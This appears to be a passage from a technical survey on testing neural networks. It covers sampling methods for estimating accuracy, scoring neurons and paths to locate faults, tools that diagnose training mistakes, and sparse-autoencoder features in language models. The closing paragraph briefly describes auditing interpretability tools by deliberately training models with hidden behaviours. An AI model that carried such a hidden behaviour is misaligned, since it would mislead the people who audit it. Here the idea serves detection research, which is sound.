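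Cross Entropy-based Sampling (CES) aims only to estimate the network's accuracy well. It tries to pick a small set of inputs that resembles the whole collection in the outputs they produce at the network's last hidden layer. It starts with 30 random inputs and adds five at a time. For each addition, it draws 300 random groups of five and keeps the one that gives the lowest cross-entropy between the sample and the collection. Cross-entropy measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. The accuracy estimate is the share of the final sample that the network gets right.

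A representative sample will contain few failures if the network is accurate. If a network is 99.05% accurate, a random sample of 50 has a 62% chance of containing no failures, in which case the tester would estimate the accuracy at 100%. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, saw this happen in 18 of 30 runs of random sampling with a small budget on such a network.

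Their own method, DeepEST, looks for failures and corrects for doing so. It picks the first input at random. After that, it makes four out of five picks by a score that should indicate failure, such as low confidence or high surprise, and the rest at random. The random picks keep it from getting stuck among inputs that look suspicious but are fine. After each pick it makes an estimate:

estimate at this step = (failures found earlier + y/q) / N

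N is the number of inputs in the collection, q is the program's probability of picking this input, and y is 1 if the input fails and 0 if it doesn't. The final failure rate is the average over all the steps.

Suppose N is 10,000, the program has found ten failures, and the next input had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked. If that input fails, the step's estimate is (10 + 1,000)/10,000 = 0.101. An input with a 1 in 10,000 chance would have given 1.001. A failure that the program was ten times as likely to pick therefore counts for about a tenth as much. A single estimate can be far off, even above 1, but the errors average out.

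With 200 labels, the average number of failures found was:

| Network and data | Accuracy | Random | CES | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, confidence and surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 44.6 | 11.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.7% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 65.1 | 24.1 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 33.8 | 106.1 | 70.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 13.0 | 85.0 | 24.9 |
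| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 55.8 | 131.2 | 108.7 |

The abstract says that DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing methods. The confidence version achieved this on three of the networks. On the other two, which fail often, it found only two to three times as many as CES.

The confidence version found the most failures but gave the worse estimates, with a mean squared error between 1.2 and 7.2 times that of random sampling. The version that combines confidence with surprise had a much smaller error than random sampling on the first three networks, in one case a seventeenth as large, but 1.5 to 2 times the error on the two VGG16 networks. CES had a larger error than random sampling on three of the five networks, so matching the collection more closely didn't reliably reduce the error.

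Hu and colleagues suggest this is because CES and PACE, another method for estimating accuracy, depend on the outputs of a hidden layer that the tester has to choose. With a poorly chosen layer, both methods did worse than random sampling. They did better than random sampling only when the researchers picked the layer by hand, and a tester without labels has no obvious way to find the right one.

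### Eight samplers compared

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, added five more samplers and compared all eight on nine image classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%, and two steering networks. The new ones come from survey statistics:

| Sampler | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| SUPS | It picks each input with a probability proportional to its score. |
| RHC-S | It splits the collection at random into as many groups as there are labels, and picks one input from each in proportion to its score. |
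| SSRS | It sorts inputs with similar scores into ten groups and takes more from groups that are large or varied. |
| GBS | It uses the same kind of groups, but chooses the next group at each step to reduce the uncertainty of the estimate as much as possible. |
| 2-UPS | It picks a group in proportion to its total score, then an input at random within it. |

The example with 1,000 uncertain inputs is a simple version of SSRS, with two groups and equal numbers of labels.

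With 200 labels and low confidence as the score, the samplers found these average numbers of failures:

| Sampler | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| CES | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| GBS | 28.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
| SSRS | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| RHC-S | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| SUPS | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| 2-UPS | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

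DeepEST and 2-UPS generally gave the least accurate estimates, and most of the other methods were about equally accurate. The exception was CIFAR-100, where GBS, SSRS and plain random sampling were clearly the most accurate when confidence was the score. 2-UPS was sometimes far off because it had picked an input that the network got wrong with high confidence.

Guerriero and colleagues consider SUPS and RHC-S very good compromises because they found almost as many failures as DeepEST, or more, and gave steadier estimates. Plain random sampling is a good choice for a tester who only wants to know the accuracy. It needs no score, and its error shrank more dependably than that of any other sampler as the number of labels rose from 50 to 800. In five cases, three of them with 2-UPS, a sampler's estimate was less accurate with 800 labels than with 50.

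The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of sampler. On MNIST, SUPS found 69.8 failures with confidence but only about 25 with either version of surprise. The steering networks output an angle instead of a class, so they have no confidence score, but density-based surprise worked well on them. On one of these networks, SUPS found about 32 errors of 12.5 degrees or more with this score, compared with ten for random sampling. With scores that measure how badly an autoencoder, a second network, reconstructs the image, SUPS found only 11 or 12.

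DuFP needs a predicted class, so it can't order the answers of a system that generates text. Testers could also use the weighted estimate for a language model, because it requires only a score for each input, a known probability of picking that input, and a judgment of whether the answer is acceptable. Finding a score that predicts bad answers before anyone has read them would be the hard part.

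## What does testing show about the inside of a network?

A tester who knows which layer or neuron each test targets can look for patterns in where the failures come from, and several studies have found such patterns. To show that a particular part of the network is at fault, the tester still has to change that part and see whether the failures stop.

### Results by layer

Sun and colleagues generated tests for pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, so they could sort the results by layer. On the digit networks, sign-sign coverage tended to be lower in deeper layers, and most adversarial examples came from tests aimed at the middle layers. On a CIFAR-10 network, tests aimed at deeper layers found adversarial examples that were closer to the original images. On VGG16, tests using groups of at most 0.1% of a layer's neurons led to smaller harmful changes than tests using groups of up to 1%.

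A developer could use these patterns to plan further tests. Sun and colleagues suggest starting the search from more images when deep layers are hard to cover. Someone looking for the smallest harmful change to a photograph could begin with the deep layers.

But each pattern could arise even if no layer is faulty. On the digit network with five hidden layers, the solver has to meet 3,290 constraints for a pair in the first two hidden layers and 3,894 for a pair between the last hidden layer and the output. Coverage may be lower there only because the search is more restricted.

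The number of adversarial examples from a layer also depends on how many pairs it has. Another of the digit networks has hidden layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47 neurons and an output layer of ten, so there are 4,836 pairs between its first two hidden layers but only 470 between the last hidden layer and the output. If every pair were equally likely to yield an adversarial example, the pairs that end in the output layer would account for less than 4% of them.

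The VGG16 result is partly due to the rule that a group changes sign only if all its neurons do, because larger groups usually need a larger change to the image to meet it. The smaller groups in each pair were also arbitrary sets of neurons, so a developer couldn't conclude that the network has trouble with particular features such as wheels or ears.

Changing an image changes activations throughout the network. An image altered to test the third layer also changes activations in the first, second and fourth, so a wrong answer could come from any of these layers.

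### Scoring neurons by suspicion

Fault localisation tries to identify the part of a system that causes its failures. For ordinary software, a common method ranks lines of code by how often failing and passing tests run them. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied this method to neurons. It ran a labelled test set through a network and counted how often each hidden neuron was active when the network's answer was right and when it was wrong.

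Suppose a network fails 10 of 100 tests, and one neuron has these counts:

| | Failing tests | Passing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | AF = 8 | AP = 10 |
| Neuron inactive | IF = 2 | IP = 80 |

Two formulas from software testing, Tarantula and Ochiai, turn the counts into a suspiciousness score:

Tarantula = (AF / (AF + IF)) / (AF / (AF + IF) + AP / (AP + IP))

Ochiai = AF / √((AF + IF) × (AF + AP))

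The neuron is active on 80% of failing tests and 11% of passing ones, so its Tarantula score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.111) = 0.88. Its Ochiai score is 8 / √(10 × 18) = 0.60. A neuron that is active on every test scores 0.50 on Tarantula and 0.32 on Ochiai.

The formulas can rank neurons differently. If a neuron is active on one of ten failing tests and no passing tests, Tarantula gives it the maximum score of 1, while Ochiai gives it only 0.32. A single test can therefore put a neuron at the top of Tarantula's ranking.

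To check the scores, Eniser and colleagues took images that the network classified correctly and altered them to raise the activations of the most suspicious neurons. No pixel could change by more than 10% of its range. They then did the same with randomly chosen neurons. With ten neurons selected, the network's accuracy on the altered images was:

| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | Random neurons |
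|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, five hidden layers of 30 neurons | 23% | 20% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, least accurate of three networks | 20% | 16% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, most accurate of three networks | 62% | 88% | 91% |

A third formula, D*, worked about as well on digits but did no better than random choice on CIFAR-10. On the digit networks, most of the suspicious neurons were in the deeper hidden layers. On one CIFAR-10 network, their location depended on the formula, and D* mostly selected neurons in early layers.

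Eniser and colleagues conclude that the suspicious neurons have poorly trained weights, but a neuron that works properly could produce the same results. They score neurons separately for each class. Among pictures of sevens, the network probably misclassifies those that look like ones, and a neuron that correctly responds to the shape of a one will be active on those and inactive on the rest. It will get a high score, and raising its activation will make the network classify other sevens as ones, even though its weights are fine. Eniser and colleagues did not adjust the suspicious neurons to see whether the original mistakes went away.

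### From neurons to paths

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that scoring neurons one at a time overlooks how a mistake spreads through the layers. Their method looks for suspicious paths:

1. Start with the network's score for the class it chose, and divide the score among the neurons in the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. Repeat this back to the input. If a neuron has a share of 6 and two earlier neurons contributed 2 and 1 to its sum, they receive 4 and 2.
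2. In each layer, keep the smallest set of neurons whose shares add up to more than 70% of the score.
3. Count how often each neuron in these sets is active on right and wrong answers, and calculate its suspiciousness.
4. Link the most suspicious neurons in successive layers into a path.
5. Alter images to activate the path one layer at a time, while keeping the earlier layers active.

The abstract reports a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. Each figure is the share of failing generated images that activated the suspected neurons, averaged over networks and numbers of neurons. Both methods generate images in order to activate those neurons, so a high figure mainly shows that the generator worked. The experiment had no list of known faults, so the figures don't measure the share of known faults that each method found.

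The comparison also uses a different formula for each method, Tarantula for the path method's 96.75% and Ochiai for DeepFault's 89.90%. Averaging the detailed results gives 97% for the path method and 34% for DeepFault with Tarantula. With Ochiai, DeepFault scores higher, at 90% compared with 61% for the path method.

The path method caused more misclassifications than DeepFault. On the most accurate CIFAR-10 network, with 50 neurons and Tarantula, accuracy fell to 31% on the path method's images and 86% on DeepFault's. On the digit networks, however, the path method changed the images 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in total as DeepFault did, and larger changes are likely to cause more mistakes whichever neurons they target.

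### Finding faults in training code and settings

Other tools look for the mistake that a programmer made before or during training, such as a poor choice of learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four such tools on 22 faulty models. Thirteen came from a program that plants faults in working models. The other nine had real faults and were the only ones left from a benchmark of 58 after checks on whether the faults could be reproduced.

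Recall is the share of a model's faults that a tool reports, and precision is the share of the reported faults that are correct. Humbatova and colleagues first counted an answer as correct only if it matched the known fix. This may be unfair, since a different change might work just as well. They therefore spent up to 48 hours on each model, changing settings one at a time and training every version ten times. They counted any version at least as accurate as the known fix as an alternative fix, and found an average of 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real one.

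| Tool | How it works | Recall, known fix | Recall, with alternatives | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | It trains 20 copies and compares their training records with those of deliberately broken models. | 0.31 | 0.61 | 271 s |
| NeuraLint | It checks the program against 23 rules without training it. | 0.22 | 0.39 | 9 s |
| UMLAUT | It checks the program and monitors one training run. | 0.21 | 0.25 | 44 s |
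| DeepDiagnosis | It monitors one training run and often stops it early. | 0.15 | 0.20 | 6 s |

The average times cover only the models that all four tools could handle. When only the known fix counted as correct, NeuraLint had the highest precision, at 0.23. When alternative fixes also counted, DeepFD's precision was 0.41 according to the abstract, but its results for individual models average 0.37, slightly below NeuraLint's 0.40.

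DeepFD's lead in recall may come partly from naming many settings. It can name only five kinds of setting, and it named about three of them for each planted fault. Nine of those faults were of a kind it can detect, and it named the right setting for four. Picking three of the five settings at random would be right for five or six on average. DeepFD's recall doubled when Humbatova and colleagues allowed alternative fixes, but they scored each tool by its best match with any of the fixes, and a tool that names several settings has more chances to match one. DeepFD may also have had an advantage on the real faults, because they came from the benchmark its developers had used.

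Some of UMLAUT's advice was wrong. In 20 of the 22 cases, it recommended changing the last layer's activation function to softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, but in 73% of those cases the layer already used softmax. Humbatova and colleagues left these recommendations out of the scores, so a developer would see more wrong recommendations than the precision figures indicate.

The researchers report that all four tools give stable results, but they tested this only for UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis, which each gave the same output in all 20 runs. NeuraLint doesn't train the model, so its answer shouldn't vary. DeepFD combines 20 training runs into one answer, and the researchers obtained only one answer for each model.

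### Does changing the blamed part remove the failure?

The most useful measure of fault localisation is whether changing the part identified as faulty removes the failure. The alternative fixes come close to this standard because each restored a model's accuracy. The neuron experiments do not, because they create new failures without removing existing ones. Hashemifar and colleagues mention two tools, CARE and BIRDNN, that adjust the neurons they identify as faulty.

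Suppose a network misreads 100 sevens as ones. The tester weakens a suspicious neuron, and the network now reads 70 of them correctly. Three further checks would show how much this means:

- The tester should include sevens that played no part in calculating the suspiciousness scores. Otherwise the repair may only fit those particular images.
- The network should still read other digits correctly. If it now misreads 300 ones as sevens, the neuron was probably doing its job.
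- The same change to randomly chosen neurons in that layer should correct far fewer sevens. If it corrects 65, the score has told the tester very little.

Even a repair that passes these checks may not identify a unique cause. If 28 different changes to a program each restore its accuracy, the fault has no single correct location.

### Splitting activations into features

In a language model, a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things, so blaming one neuron may explain little. A sparse autoencoder tries to find more meaningful units. It is a second network that describes each hidden state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a long list. If h is the hidden state, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is its strength, then:

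h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Training adjusts the features so that the sum is as close to h as possible. For example, suppose b is zero and the hidden state is (3, 4). Both numbers are nonzero, but a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5 describes the state.

The Qwen Team released sparse autoencoders for seven language models in May 2026 (*Qwen-Scope*). A hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and its autoencoder has about 65,000 features. Depending on the version, at most 50 or 100 of these features can be active for any one token.

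In one example, the team did change the part of the network it blamed. A model had answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the features by activation, found a strong one associated with Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. The evidence that this feature caused the error is stronger than the evidence against DeepFault's neurons, but it comes from a single case. The feature may also only be how the model writes Chinese, which would not explain why it switched languages.

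Features can also help classify text. The researchers calculated how much more often each feature was active on toxic texts than on harmless ones, and used the few with the largest difference as a detector. On new English texts, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.90. The best layers were in the middle and later parts of the models. These results show that the features contain information about toxicity in the input, but not that they can detect the models' own failures.

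### Measuring benchmarks by their features

*Qwen-Scope* also uses features to compare benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Two questions can differ in wording but test the same skill, for example "What percentage of a person's spools of thread are blue?" and "What percentage of a person's socks are red?"

The researchers record which features are active at the last token of each question. If N is the number of questions, F the number of different features that the benchmark activates, and cₙ the average share of those features that n random questions activate, then:

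redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

Suppose four questions all activate the same two features. Any one question activates both, so the redundancy is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 2. If each question activated two features that no other question activated, F would be 8 and the redundancy would be (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1)/8 = 0.31.

To check this measure, the researchers tested 26 models, saved at different stages of training or trained on different mixtures of data. They calculated how well random subsets of questions from each of 17 benchmarks preserved the models' ranking. When a benchmark had more redundant features, a smaller subset was generally enough, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85. Because there were only 17 benchmarks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.95.

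Benchmark size may explain part of this correlation. Doubling a benchmark by adding similar questions introduces few new features, so its redundancy rises. A random tenth of the larger benchmark also contains twice as many questions, so it ranks the models more reliably. In *Qwen-Scope*, however, some smaller benchmarks are more redundant than larger ones. GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics problems, is more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000 general questions, and SuperGPQA has low redundancy despite its 26,529 questions. A correlation that controlled for size would be more convincing.

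For two benchmarks, with feature sets F₁ and F₂, the overlap is:

overlap = (features in both F₁ and F₂) / (features in F₁)

MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. MATH therefore activates about six times as many features in total. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, a symmetrical measure of this overlap correlated at 0.68 with how similarly models scored on the two benchmarks. The correlation rose to 0.76 when the researchers controlled for the models' general ability.

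They conclude that a test suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K. Dropping it may be reasonable for ranking models during development, where it would save computing time, but it is riskier for finding failures, since 37% of GSM8K's features don't appear in MATH. Like any coverage measure, the overlap also doesn't show whether the model's answers are right. A model could solve a hard problem and get an easy one wrong even though both activate the same features.

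### Can testers judge the autoencoders?

These measures depend on the features, and another autoencoder trained on the same model might produce different features. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect tests, many of them in the SAEBench suite. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of these tests and found that two should not be used.

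Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the features most closely linked to the irrelevant attribute, in this case gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features that matter most to a classifier for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work.

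When 500 features were removed, both scores fell during training, as if the autoencoders were getting worse. Chanin also scored a single autoencoder five times with different random seeds. With 50 features removed, the average score on targeted probe perturbation was 0.094, but the scores of two autoencoders would need to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to give a reliable comparison. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal gave lower scores to better autoencoders when it removed many features.

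The most reliable test trains simple classifiers on a few features, using 113 datasets. With five features, a difference of 0.008 was enough for a reliable comparison. Even this test had trouble distinguishing similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished them. Four of the seven measured how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, which doesn't show whether its features are meaningful.

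Chanin's results don't refute the measurements in *Qwen-Scope*, because the paper checked its redundancy measure against actual model rankings. But the results make it hard to know whether a figure such as the 63% overlap describes the model or the particular autoencoder. *Qwen-Scope* released autoencoders with limits of 50 and 100 active features, so one check would be to calculate the overlap with each and see whether it changes.

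### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools describe a network's internal activity in sentences. Activation Oracles, an example Anthropic listed in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations.

Testing these tools raises the oracle problem again, because nobody has known answers for what an activation means. Testers can create cases with known answers by training models to have a specific hidden behaviour, then counting how often the tool reports it in those models and in ordinary ones. Suppose the tool reports the behaviour in 90 of 100 altered models and 5 of 100 ordinary ones. The tool would help people decide which models to examine first, but anyone who relied on it alone would miss one altered model in ten.
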